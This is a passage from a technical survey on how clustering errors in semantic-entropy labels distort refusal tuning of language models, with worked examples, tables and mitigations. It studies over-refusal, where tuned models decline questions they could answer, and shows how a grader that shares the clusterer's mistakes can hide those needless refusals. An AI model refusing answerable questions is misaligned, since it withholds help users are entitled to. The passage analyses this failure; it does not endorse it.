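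An NLI model may not help even with short answers. Chejarla had eight open-weight models answer 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and first grouped the answers by exact match after removing differences in case, punctuation and articles. In a second run, two answers counted as equivalent if they matched exactly or if a small NLI model classified each as entailing the other. This lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method based on agreement. With five samples, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.808.

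The second rule kept all the exact matches and the NLI model could only add merges, so false splits by the NLI model can't explain the fall. One possible cause is the 8% of merges that were clearly wrong. Another is that correct merges removed useful information. A model that alternates between "Yale" and "Yale University" may be wrong more often than one that gives the same string every time, and exact matching would pick up that difference. Chejarla did not test either explanation, and cautions that the result may not hold for larger NLI models.

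If the second explanation is right, exact matching could predict errors better and still produce worse labels. It would separate "Yale" from "Yale University" and might label a question unknown even when every answer was correct. Because AUROC measures ranking rather than which questions cross τ, a two-point loss can't be converted into a number of flipped labels.

### How far one error moves the entropy

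For a cluster with a share p of all samples, the earlier formula for a false split becomes p · h(a), where a and 1 − a are the fractions of the cluster in the two parts. When all ten answers are equivalent, p is 1, so separating one answer gives an entropy of 0.325 and splitting them equally gives 0.693. The table shows these and other errors at three of the thresholds that Tjandra and colleagues tried.

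| Correct sizes | Sizes found | Entropy | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9, 1 | 0 → 0.325 | flips to unknown | no flip | no flip |
| 10 | 8, 2 | 0 → 0.500 | flips to unknown | flips to unknown | no flip |
| 10 | 5, 5 | 0 → 0.693 | flips to unknown | flips to unknown | no flip |
| 10 | 7, 2, 1 | 0 → 0.802 | flips to unknown | flips to unknown | flips to unknown |
| 9, 1 | 8, 1, 1 | 0.325 → 0.639 | no flip | flips to unknown | no flip |
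| 5, 5 | 10 | 0.693 → 0 | flips to known | flips to known | no flip |
| 4, 3, 3 | 6, 4 | 1.089 → 0.673 | no flip | no flip | flips to known |

At τ = 0.25, any false split of a unanimous set flips its label, while a false merge flips a label only if all ten answers end up in one cluster. At 0.75, a unanimous set's label flips only if the set splits into at least three clusters, because the entropy of two clusters is at most ln 2, or 0.693. False merges are then more dangerous. In the last row, the model gave three different answers, none of them more than four times, yet the question is labeled known and the model learns to repeat whichever answer it gave as its standard response.

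Small differences in τ can also change the label. The exact entropy of an eight-to-two split is 0.5004, so it flips the label at τ = 0.5 but not at τ = 0.51. Ten samples allow only a few entropy values in this range, and when τ is very close to one of them, the label depends on a negligible difference.

False splits partly offset the bias from small samples. McCabe and colleagues found that entropy computed from ten samples is usually lower than entropy from 100, because a small sample misses some of the model's rarer answers. They note that a high rate of false splits raises the estimate. But the two biases may not cancel on a given question, and correcting only the small-sample bias can make the effect of clustering errors worse.

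A standard entropy correction, due to Chao and Shen, treats answers that appear only once as a sign that other answers have not yet been sampled. False splits often create such answers. When the clusterer wrongly separates one of ten equivalent answers from the rest, the correction raises the entropy from 0.325 to 0.53, enough to flip the label at τ = 0.5 as well as at 0.25.

### From error rates to flip rates

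None of these audits counted label flips, so any estimate of their frequency depends on assumptions about how errors are distributed. The simplest is that errors are independent. Suppose ten answers all have the same meaning, and each of the nine comparisons with the first answer wrongly fails 5% of the time. At least one comparison would then fail for 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, of such questions. Those questions would have more than one cluster, and at τ = 0.25 all of their labels would flip to unknown.

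At τ = 0.5, one stray answer is not enough to flip the label, and the chance that two or more comparisons fail is about 7%. At 0.75, the answers have to form three or more clusters, with at least three answers outside the largest, which happens for fewer than one question in a thousand. The same error rate would therefore corrupt the labels of 37% of the unanimous questions at one threshold and almost none at another.

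Assuming that failures are independent is unrealistic because a clusterer that fails to match two wordings fails for every copy of them. If it wrongly rejects about half of the comparisons on one question in ten and makes no mistakes on the other questions, the average failure rate is still 5%.

If the rejected answers match one another, each affected question has two clusters of roughly equal size and an entropy near 0.69.

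| Threshold | Flips if failures are independent | Flips if failures fall on one question in ten |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.25 | 37% | 10% |
| τ = 0.5 | 7% | 10% |
| τ = 0.75 | under 0.1% | 0% |

Concentrated errors affect fewer questions at the strictest threshold, but each error is larger, so raising τ from 0.25 to 0.5 no longer removes any flips. The number of failed comparisons is also a poor measure of the damage. If the first of ten answers is worded oddly, all nine comparisons with it may fail, but the other nine answers can still match one another. This leaves one cluster of one answer and another of nine, the same sizes as after a single failure.

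The published accuracy figures can't simply replace the 5% in this calculation. Kuhn and colleagues report 92.7% accuracy on TriviaQA, or 22 errors in 300. If the chance that a comparison wrongly fails were 7.3%, about half of all unanimous questions would be split into multiple clusters. But the 22 errors may include false merges as well as false splits, and only comparisons between equivalent answers can produce a false split.

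Suppose half of the 300 cases involved equivalent answers. The failure rate on those 150 cases would be nearly 15% (22 in 150) if all the errors were false splits, and zero if all were false merges. Predicting flips therefore requires separate counts of the two kinds of error, and of the equivalent and different pairs in the audit.

Lamb and colleagues' result gives a more direct limit. If their 94% is a share of questions, clustering errors could flip at most 6% of the labels in their sample at any threshold, because a label can't flip unless its question has a clustering error. Most of those errors involved refusals, so flips that train a model to decline questions it can answer would be rarer still. This limit applies to short factual answers clustered with a large NLI model. Error rates can be much higher for long answers, code and incoherent samples.

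For comparison, Chejarla measured how often a decision changes when the answers are sampled again. The rule accepted an answer only if all five samples agreed, which works like a very strict threshold. Decisions differed between two separate sets of five samples on 9.9% of items, ranging from 6.0% to 17.0% across the eight models. The items included mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where grouping is easy, so most of this variation came from the samples.

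A clustering flip rate of a few percent would therefore be smaller than the noise already in many labels. It is still a separate problem, because drawing more samples steadies the entropy estimate but doesn't correct a clusterer that always separates the same two wordings. Clustering errors also tend to favour one label, whereas differences between two random draws from the same model are equally likely to go either way.

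### A fixed threshold or a fixed share

Clustering errors affect the labels differently under the original R-Tuning-U rule, which marks the most uncertain half of the questions as unknown instead of using a fixed τ.

If a clusterer raised every question's entropy by 0.2, the ranking would stay the same, so no label based on it would flip. With a fixed τ of 0.5, every question with nine matching answers and one different answer would flip, because its entropy would rise from 0.325 to 0.525. Tjandra and colleagues could have partly avoided this by settling on a higher τ, since they chose it by testing the trained models.

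False splits can't raise entropy equally for all questions. Entropy has the most room to rise when all ten answers are equivalent, and none when they have ten different meanings. The increase also depends on wording. If a training set mixes one-word answers with full sentences, an NLI clusterer may move many of the questions answered in sentences into the uncertain half, which shifts questions with shorter answers into the known half.

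This displacement can double the number of flips. Take 1,000 questions, half of them unknown under correct clustering, and suppose that false splits raise the uncertainty of 60 known questions far above the cut-off. A fixed threshold produces 60 flips, all from known to unknown. The ranking rule keeps 500 questions in each half, so it also moves the 60 least uncertain of the original unknown questions to known. That makes 120 flips, half of them on questions where the clusterer made no mistake. Both rules make the model too cautious on the first 60 questions, but the ranking rule also trains it to answer 60 questions on which its samples disagreed.

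Ties create a further problem for the ranking rule. In Chejarla's data, all ten samples agreed on 67.6% of items, which therefore had an entropy of exactly zero. A rule that labels half of such a set unknown would have to include 17.6% of the items from this unanimous group, or about a quarter of the group. Entropy gives no basis for choosing among them. Any false split would therefore determine which ones are labelled unknown, because wrongly separating even one answer from the rest would rank a question above all those still at zero.

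## What flipped labels do to the trained model

A flipped label does harm only if fine-tuning on it changes how the model behaves. Tjandra and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They tuned copies of one model using the same questions, sampled answers and training method, but took the labels for some copies from DeBERTa and for others from the Llama-3-70B judge, their two clusterers. Any consistent difference between the tuned models therefore comes from the labels.

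### One model, two clusterers

Accuracy on the questions a model chooses to answer is a poor way to compare such models, because a model could answer ten easy questions, refuse thousands of others and still score well. Tjandra and colleagues therefore devised the accuracy-engagement distance (AED), which counts both wrong answers and lost right ones:

AED = √((I² + (D − C)²) / 2D²)

Here D is the number of questions, I the number of wrong answers and C the number of right ones. The formula gives the distance from an ideal model that answers everything correctly, which scores 0. A model that refuses every question scores 0.71, and a model that gets every question wrong scores 1, the worst possible score. One sentence of the paper reverses the two ends of the scale, but the formula and the results are clear. For a model that never refuses, the AED is its error rate.

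The table gives the averages. "Same" means held-out questions from the dataset used for tuning, and "other" means questions from different datasets.

| Source of the labels | Sentences, same | Sentences, other | Short answers, same | Short answers, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B judge | 0.364 | 0.406 | 0.428 | 0.473 |
| DeBERTa | 0.411 | 0.432 | 0.427 | 0.482 |
| String entropy (R-Tuning-U) | 0.521 | 0.541 | 0.438 | 0.485 |
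| Correctness (R-Tuning) | 0.399 | 0.438 | 0.469 | 0.508 |
| No tuning | 0.380 | 0.425 | 0.467 | 0.525 |

When the model answered in sentences, tuning on the judge's labels improved it, tuning on DeBERTa's labels made it slightly worse, and tuning on labels from string entropy made it much worse. With short answers on the same dataset, the judge and DeBERTa tied, and string entropy came close to them. Errors of form would produce this pattern, because short answers leave less room for differences in wording.

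The gap between the clusterers varies widely by dataset, though. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, sentence answers scored 0.353 with the judge's labels and 0.438 with DeBERTa's. On a mixture of three datasets that includes BioASQ, they scored 0.319 and 0.421. On the other three datasets, the gap was only 0.012 to 0.022. Standard deviations over three training runs were at most 0.018 for the two large gaps, so those gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

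Tuning on DeBERTa's labels for NQ, which consists of Google search questions, made the model worse at biomedical questions. It scored 0.404 on the full BioASQ set, compared with 0.318 when tuned on the judge's labels or not tuned at all. DeBERTa may split technical sentences more often, but that can't fully explain the decline, because these labels came from search questions.

Based on a rough estimate from the same formula, most of the damage was probably over-refusal, meaning that the model declined questions it could have answered. The untuned model scored 0.354 on the held-out BioASQ questions, so it got about 65% of them right if it answered them all. Tuning on string-entropy labels raised the score to 0.654. If tuning didn't add wrong answers, that score means the model answered only 8% to 15% of the questions correctly. The same calculation for DeBERTa's labels gives 38% to 49%.

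The experiment covers one model with 8 billion parameters and 2,000 training questions per dataset. Tjandra and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and the tuned models could not reproduce all of their training labels, so the labels might matter more with fuller training. They also chose τ separately for each clusterer, using the same held-out questions that supply the "same" columns. This inflates those scores a little. It also means a higher τ can compensate for a clusterer that splits too much, so the gap could be wider at a shared τ.

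A separate comparison on other datasets covered all nine thresholds. For sentence answers, the judge's labels gave the best trade-off between right and wrong answers across the range, although each model was trained only once. No method led for short answers.

The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody counted the flipped labels. DeBERTa and the judge must have labelled some questions differently, but the number of wrong labels from either is unknown. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how much each flipped label harms the trained model on average.

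### Needless refusals and unfounded answers

A model trained on false "unknown" labels learns to refuse questions it can answer. If the false labels are "known" instead, it learns to state one of several guesses without expressing doubt.

A lower AED is better. If a model answers everything, refusing a question it would have got right raises the AED by about as much as refusing one it would have got wrong lowers it. As refusals accumulate, a needless refusal raises the AED by more than a justified one lowers it. A hospital might prefer many needless refusals to one invented dose, but the developer of a trivia app might not accept that many refusals to avoid one wrong answer, so we can't tell from the AED which kind of flip is worse in a given use.

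Flips in one direction also change the balance of the training set. An and colleagues fixed the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share that kept their answers. As that share rose, the tuned models gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The effect was strong on TriviaQA and SciQ, where the model knew most of the answers, and weaker on NQ and SimpleQA. A clusterer that mainly makes false splits lowers the share of known labels, so it should reduce both right and wrong answers, while false merges should increase both. This experiment varied the mix of questions without changing their labels, so it measures only the effect of the balance, whereas real flips also give particular questions the wrong target.

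Over-refusal is common even without a clusterer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which tuning on correctness labels cut accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on NQ. The paper attributes over-refusal to two kinds of conflict in the labels.

In a static conflict, two questions that are close together in the model's internal representation have opposite labels. Zhu and colleagues measured this as the share of unknown questions that have a known question above a cut-off in cosine similarity. Even with a cut-off of 0.97, the share was substantial in several models and datasets. False splits can add such conflicts. If the clusterer separates "Paris" from "It's Paris" but groups all the answers about Madrid, two nearly identical questions about capitals get opposite labels.

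Tuning changes what the model can answer, which creates a dynamic conflict. Zhu and colleagues briefly tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. Among MMLU exam questions where the model had given the right option a probability below one half before tuning, that probability rose on 69%. A label made before training can therefore be out of date by the end, even with perfect clustering.

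An and colleagues have related evidence that training on ambiguous examples does harm. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's hidden states, to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. They then tuned Qwen3-8B on three equally large sets of questions, those on which the probe was most, moderately and least confident. On TriviaQA, a combined score for answering and refusing well was 77.6, 74.6 and 73.2 out of 100, respectively. They attribute the decline to label noise near the boundary between what the model knows and what it doesn't. The model may also learn less from borderline questions even when their labels are right. The loss of 4.4 points is modest given that the probe's AUROC was below 0.6 for the tenth of questions nearest the boundary.

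An and Xu found a much larger failure when they repeated Tjandra and colleagues' method with a DeBERTa clusterer. They tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and measured the share of all questions the model answered correctly.

| Training method | Pararel | TriviaQA | NQ | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 48.8% | 68.4% | 37.1% | 65.3% |
| Fine-tuning on semantic-entropy labels | 45.9% | 24.0% | 9.4% | 9.2% |
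| Fine-tuning on correctness labels | 40.5% | 26.3% | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on semantic-entropy data | 35.1% | 47.3% | 13.0% | 46.4% |

Training on correctness labels, which need no clusterer, led to nearly the same collapse on the three unfamiliar datasets as training on entropy-based labels. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own outputs instead of training it to copy fixed targets, kept far more of the accuracy on TriviaQA and SciQ with the same entropy-based training data. Most of the collapse therefore seems to come from how fine-tuning extends refusal to unfamiliar questions. Clustering errors may add to it, but these results don't show how much.

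Other evidence suggests that some wrong labels do little harm. Asaria and colleagues compared labels based on token probabilities with labels based on correctness and found no detectable difference on any of six models, even though the probability labels still marked many confident errors as known. They compared the models at matched coverage, meaning that the models answered the same share of questions. This fairly tests whether a model refuses the right questions, but it removes any difference in how often the model refuses, which is where one-sided flips should show up first.

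The missing experiment would deliberately flip a set share of the labels, retrain the model and count the new refusals. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) comes close. It traces abstention to individual fine-tuning examples and compares the effects of deleting, upweighting and rewriting them. A false split has the same effect on a training example as rewriting its answer as "I don't know". However, the study examines ordinary fine-tuning data, not clustering errors.

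### When random flips average out

Work on classification with noisy labels gives some idea of what such an experiment would find, if we treat the model as a classifier that decides whether to answer or refuse. If one label in ten flips at random, about nine in ten labels in a group of similar questions are still right, so the best decision for that group doesn't change. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) shows that when every wrong label is equally likely, an ideal classifier with c classes withstands noise as long as the share of wrong labels is below (c − 1)/c, which is 50% for two classes.

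Clusterers seldom make both kinds of error equally often. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, analyse flips whose probability depends on the correct label. Let a be the chance that a known label flips to unknown and b the chance of the reverse. Let p be the probability, judging by everything the classifier can tell about a question, that its correct label is known. The noisy label is then "known" with probability p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b. An ideal classifier trained on noisy labels answers when this exceeds one half, which happens when

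p > (½ − b) / (1 − a − b)

With clean labels it would answer whenever p exceeded 0.5. The next table shows how flips move that bar.

| Known flipped to unknown | Unknown flipped to known | The classifier answers when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.71 |
| 0% | 20% | 0.38 |

If false splits and false merges flip labels at equal rates, the classifier's cut-off for answering stays where it was. An excess of false splits makes the classifier abstain more often, and an excess of false merges makes it abstain less often. In both cases it can still rank questions, because the chance of a "known" label still rises with p. Only the cut-off is misplaced, and it can be corrected.

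The formula describes a language model only approximately, because the model chooses words rather than one of two classes. Suppose it gives the opening of "I don't know" a probability of 40% and two competing names 35% and 25%. If it always picks the most probable continuation, it refuses, even though the two names together have a probability of 60%. With short answers, this could make a tuned model refuse more often than the formula implies.

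The bigger problem is the assumption that all questions with the same correct label are equally likely to have it flipped. Clustering errors depend on the answers' length, notation and precision, so the risk varies between questions. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) analyze this kind of noise in *Label Noise*. Training as usual is close to the best possible strategy where the noise leaves the more probable label unchanged, but more data of the same kind doesn't help where the noise reverses that label. If such reversals affect a fraction ε of the examples in a two-class problem, no learning method can guarantee an excess error below ε/2 without further assumptions. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) has a similar result, with an unavoidable error proportional to the noise level.

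The damage from flipped labels depends on where they fall as well as how many there are. In tests on synthetic data, Oyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on points from up to ten classes. When flips were concentrated far from the true class boundaries, accuracy fell considerably with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong, well below the tipping point for uniform noise. False splits can follow this pattern because, at a low τ, they put "unknown" labels on some of the questions the model answers most consistently. If those questions also resemble one another, the model may learn the errors as a rule.

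### Refusing by type of question

Clustering errors are likely to be concentrated in questions that ask for dates or lists, because their answers often vary in precision or completeness. Suppose a training set of 1,000 questions includes 200 that ask for a date, and a correct clustering would label 140 of those "known". If the clusterer wrongly splits the answers to 60 of the 140, then 80 date questions are labeled "known" and 120 "unknown", although only 6% of all labels have flipped. A classifier that could tell only that a question asks for a date would learn to refuse every date question.

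If the same 60 flips were spread evenly over 700 known questions of every type, only about 12 would fall on date questions. The date questions would then have 128 "known" labels and 72 "unknown" labels, and the same classifier would still answer them.

This is a prediction, not an observed result. Tjandra and colleagues, An and colleagues, and An and Xu report refusals by dataset, not by the type of answer required. A real language model's hidden states can also encode more about a question than its type. If they distinguish dates the model has learned from dates it would have to guess, fine-tuning may use that difference and fit the 60 flipped labels as exceptions.

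*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers indirect evidence on what makes refusal generalise. It distinguishes "connected" hallucinations, which draw on what a model has learned about a question's subject, from "unconnected" ones, which do not. One experiment trained a model to refuse 1,000 questions that led to unconnected hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it got right. The model then refused only 28% of the questions that led to connected hallucinations. Even when it was trained on the connected kind, it refused only 33% of new examples. The paper attributes this to the model's hidden states, which are similar across unconnected cases but too varied across connected ones for the model to learn a common pattern.

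By that reasoning, flipped labels should affect how the model handles new questions when the mislabeled questions look alike to it. That is plausible for questions that begin "In what year" but unlikely for questions whose sampled answers happened to include an odd paraphrase. A developer could test this by clustering the same samples with and without a rule that handles dates correctly, tuning a model on each set of labels, and comparing how often the two models refuse date questions that the original model answered correctly.

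### When the grader makes the same mistakes

All of these results depend on a grader, which has to judge whether two texts give the same answer, as a clusterer does. If both make the same mistakes, the damage to the trained model may not show up in the evaluation.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for AUROC. Grading errors that are unrelated to an uncertainty score add noise and can pull its AUROC towards 0.5, but they don't favour one method over another. If the errors are correlated with the score, they bias its AUROC upwards or downwards, depending on the direction of the correlation.

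They then tested seven graders with eight uncertainty methods, four models and four datasets, and found such a link in answer length. Some graders that measure word overlap give long answers lower marks, and some uncertainty methods give them higher uncertainty, so the two appear to agree about which answers are bad. Answer length alone was a competitive predictor of errors under graders based on word overlap or embeddings, but it came last under LLM graders. The LLM graders also agreed best with human verdicts on 450 answers that four people had each marked.

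Length could hide clustering errors in the same way. If an NLI clusterer splits long answers with the same meaning, and the grader also marks long answers down, the grader will count the original answers as wrong and the trained model's refusals will look justified.

Differences in precision can do the same. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Ten of its right answers are full dates where the reference gives only the year, and the grader marks such answers wrong. The clusterer splits the samples for questions like these, so the tuned model refuses all ten, along with 15 of the 20 questions it used to get wrong.

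| Model and grading | Right | Wrong | Refused | AED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, graded correctly | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Tuned, graded correctly | 70 | 5 | 25 | 0.22 |
| Untuned, with the grader's error | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Tuned, with the grader's error | 70 | 5 | 25 | 0.22 |

Tuning made the model slightly worse by this measure, but the faulty grader's scores show a large improvement. The ten needless refusals don't count as losses in those scores because the grader had already marked the ten original answers wrong. Using the same grader to choose τ would also distort the choice, since thresholds at which the model refuses these questions would score higher.

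Some scores have this problem by definition. An and colleagues, like An and Xu, call a test question known if an automatic grader marked the original model's answer correct. When the grader wrongly rejects that answer, the question is counted as unknown, and the trained model gets credit for refusing to answer it.

Santilli and colleagues recommend LLM graders but warn against using the same model as both the grader and part of the uncertainty method, because its errors could then inflate the method's score. They add that such errors are fairly rare. Tjandra and colleagues came close to doing this. Their grader was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the untuned version of the model under test and a smaller relative of their 70B judge. They prompted it to decide whether the proposed answer meant the same as any expected answer, which is nearly the decision a clusterer makes. If the two Llama models judge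 dates or lists in similar ways, the grading may have favoured the labels from the Llama judge over those from DeBERTa.

One of the paper's results counts against shared bias as a full explanation. R-Tuning took its training labels from the same grader, so a shared bias should have helped it most, but it scored worse than training on the Llama judge's labels in all four averages. The objection still applies to the comparison between the two clusterers, because human graders might have narrowed or widened the gap between 0.364 and 0.411.

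## Ways to prevent, detect or tolerate the errors

A developer can address clustering errors at four points: before comparing answers, while comparing them, when computing the score from those comparisons, and after assigning the labels. Researchers have results from refusal tuning itself for short answers, a stronger judge, and training only on clear cases. Most of the other evidence comes from error detection, where researchers check whether a change raises AUROC. A higher AUROC makes a repair worth trying, but it doesn't show that fewer labels flip at a given τ.

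### Short answers and rules for each type of answer

Asking the model for short answers takes no extra work and removes much of the variation in wording before clustering. In the experiment by Tjandra and colleagues, it also closed the gap between the two clusterers on questions from the same dataset. A developer who wants a model that answers in sentences can still sample ten short answers for the label and generate the standard response separately as a sentence. This assumes that the model can answer the same questions correctly in both forms and that the short answers don't omit useful detail.

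The alternative is to compare only the part of the output that contains the answer. Chejarla had models put their answers in a fixed field, and used one extra call to restate any answer a program could not read. After that call, 0.18% of the low-temperature answers were still unreadable. A short program then compared the fields, using a different rule for each type of answer.

| Type | Preparation | Two answers match if | Error that remains |
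|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Remove units and thousands separators | They differ by at most one part in a million | "5 km" matches "5 m" |
| Short text | Ignore case, punctuation and articles | They are identical | "Yale" and "Yale University" stay apart |
| Option letter | Ignore case and spaces | They are identical | Almost none |
| Date | Treat a missing month or day as a wildcard | The parts that both give agree | "2000" matches two conflicting dates |

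These rules make mistakes too, but a developer can predict them by reading the rule, which isn't possible with an NLI model. The number rule keeps consecutive whole numbers apart up to about a million, whereas the grader in Xin's audit began to merge them at 10,000. Deleting units is safe in arithmetic problems, where the question usually fixes the unit. A training set with distances or prices needs a rule that converts units, because otherwise "$500" matches "£500".

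The date rule discards precision, as Chejarla points out, so the training target could be a full date that only a few samples support. Like any relaxed rule, it also makes clusters depend on the order of the answers. Chejarla specified and unit-tested the rule but had no task with date fields to evaluate it on. The trivia questions all used the short-text rule, which does not match "1 October 1998" with "October 1, 1998".

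Ellinger and Groh's date parser is a better example to follow for refusal tuning because it tracks how much precision the samples support, although their fine-tuning experiment didn't isolate the parser's effect. All such rules require someone to decide what type of answer each training question needs.

### A comparison trained on right and wrong answers

For answers that no simple rule can handle, Hoche and colleagues built an encoder in four steps, training it to recognise whether two answers to a question state the same fact.

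1. They sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference.
2. They kept the 1,720 questions that had at least two right answers and one wrong one.
3. From each question they drew a triplet of two right answers and one wrong answer, and put the question in front of all three.
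4. They trained the encoder to give the two right answers a higher similarity than a right and a wrong one.

The loss for a triplet is

max(0, s(a, n) − s(a, p) + 0.2)

where s is the cosine similarity, a and p are the right answers, and n is the wrong one. If the right pair scores 0.70 and the mixed pair 0.65, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero once the right pair is ahead by 0.2. Because the wrong answer usually shares the topic and much of the wording, the encoder can reduce the loss only by giving weight to the fact itself. In a variant that skips clustering, the mean AUROC was 0.759 with such wrong answers and 0.705 with answers to unrelated questions in their place. Leaving out the question lowered it to 0.742.

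To cluster new answers, the encoder processes each one once, together with the question, and two answers count as equivalent if their similarity exceeds 0.5. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, half of them with images, clustering this way raised the mean AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726. It also cut the time to compare 20 answers from 1.18 seconds to 0.03. This saves about 38 minutes on 2,000 training questions, which hardly matters for labels that a developer computes once.

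The gain in AUROC was 0.263 on TriviaQA and 0.231 on WebQuestions but averaged only 0.050 on the other four datasets. On TriviaQA the NLI baseline scored just 0.577. In *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores, 0.823 to 0.844, for ordinary semantic entropy on the same dataset with six models. Two of those models share names with models that Hoche and colleagues tested.

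| Dataset and model | Any length, NLI clusters | Any length, trained encoder | Short answers, ordinary semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 0.602 | 0.831 | 0.839 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.672 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| WebQuestions, Mistral-7B | 0.470 | 0.689 | 0.703 |
| WebQuestions, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.557 | 0.736 | 0.724 |

The last column comes from Cao and colleagues, whose prompt contained a sample question with an answer of one or two words. Hoche and colleagues deliberately set no limit on length. Cao and colleagues also sampled five answers at temperature 0.5 instead of 20 at 1.0, and used GPT-4.1 as the grader instead of Llama-3.1-70B. Liang and colleagues warn that papers in this field compare results despite defining correctness differently. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to length. Still, short answers with an ordinary clusterer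 did about as well as long answers with the trained encoder, so the encoder is mainly of interest to developers who need long answers.

The cut-off of 0.5 is another weakness, because the loss controls the gap between two similarities but not their values, so nothing in the training makes 0.5 the boundary between same and different meanings. After training, the average similarity was 0.80 for the shortest and longest right answers to a question, 0.57 for a right sentence and the bare reference answer, and 0.45 for a right answer and a copy with the key fact changed. These averages are in the correct order, unlike the untrained encoder's, but the last two are so close to 0.5 that many pairs of both kinds probably fall on the wrong side. The pairs also came from the same model and dataset family as the training data, so answers from other models or datasets may be harder to group correctly.

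When Hoche and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, the mean AUROC of the counting form of semantic entropy rose from 0.724 to 0.751. But a cut-off of 0.7 would also separate the average full-sentence answer from the bare name it contains. If a model sometimes answers with a sentence and sometimes with just the name, the higher cut-off could put more false "unknown" labels on questions the model can answer, despite the better AUROC.

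The encoder also needs reference answers for training, although a developer can take them from a public dataset and then label other questions without any. A bigger problem is that the training assumes all right answers to a question mean the same thing. This does little harm when the answers are a year and a full date, but when they are "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" as headache remedies, it trains the encoder to treat two different drugs as equivalent. Every training comparison also includes at least one right answer, so the encoder is never trained to tell one wrong answer from another. Models often give several different wrong guesses to questions they can't answer, and merging those guesses produces a false "known" label. The higher AUROC suggests that the encoder separates many of them anyway, but Hoche and colleagues give no error rate for such pairs.

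### Combining several comparisons

In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the standard components and used them in stages. Their clusterer first groups identical answers, then merges any pair with an embedding similarity above 0.92. An NLI model scores the remaining pairs, and the clusterer merges those that score 0.8 or more. In strict mode, the score is the average entailment probability over both directions, or zero if a contradiction is likely. In loose mode, it is the higher of the two probabilities.

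In a last stage, the clusterer tries splitting or merging the pairs near that limit and keeps a change if it lowers a total "energy" by more than 0.1. The energy is low when answers in the same cluster are similar and entail each other, and when answers in different clusters contradict each other.

The full method also rephrases each question three times and samples eight answers to each version, but the paper reports results for clustering and rephrasing separately. When Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B answered from memory, as in refusal tuning, the staged clustering alone raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.016 to 0.042, with the largest gain on TriviaQA (from 0.828 to 0.870). The gains were larger when the models had a passage to read (0.116 and 0.173), but the baselines there were only 0.614 and 0.533. Rephrasing alone helped in three of six comparisons and hurt in the other three. Each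 result used 500 questions.

The embedding stage runs before the NLI model, so it can merge two contradictory answers before the model checks them. Full sentences that differ only in a name can have similarities close to 0.92. The method also has at least eight adjustable numbers. A developer would have to set these without reference answers or accept that the labels depend on them.

### Graded similarity in place of clusters

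A clusterer turns each comparison into a yes or a no, so a tiny change in a borderline score can move the entropy a long way. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, avoid this by computing the entropy from a matrix of similarities. Suppose a model gives ten answers in two wordings, five of each, and the similarity between the two wordings is s. With one row and one column for each wording, the matrix is

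K = ½ · [1, s; s, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues, the numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space along its main directions, are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. They add up to one, so they have an ordinary entropy, called the von Neumann entropy of the matrix.

| Similarity s | Entropy with clusters, cut-off 0.5 | Entropy from the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
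| 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

As s rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the clustered entropy drops by 0.69 and the graded one by 0.01. The label can still change abruptly because τ is also a cut-off. At τ = 0.5, the graded score labels the question known only if s is above about 0.6. If the two wordings mean the same thing but the comparison gives s = 0.57, hard clustering labels the question correctly, while the graded score flips the label to unknown.

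With graded scores, small doubts about whether answers mean the same thing also add up. If all ten answers are worded differently but mean the same thing, and every pair has a similarity of 0.8, the matrix has one eigenvalue of 0.82 and nine of 0.02. The entropy is then 0.87, compared with zero for a single cluster. A developer who switches to graded scores therefore can't keep the old τ, and searching for a new one with Tjandra and colleagues' procedure means training another nine models.

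The full method of Nikitin and colleagues uses an NLI model to measure the similarity between answers. Each direction contributes 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, so a year and a full date get 1.5 out of 2. A heat kernel then spreads similarity along chains of related answers. The best version used the NLI model's predicted classes instead of its probabilities, so a borderline case still causes a jump, but a smaller one than in clustering. The method uses every pair of answers, so their order has no effect. Nikitin and colleagues also proved that ordinary semantic entropy is a special case of their method, obtained by choosing a suitable matrix.

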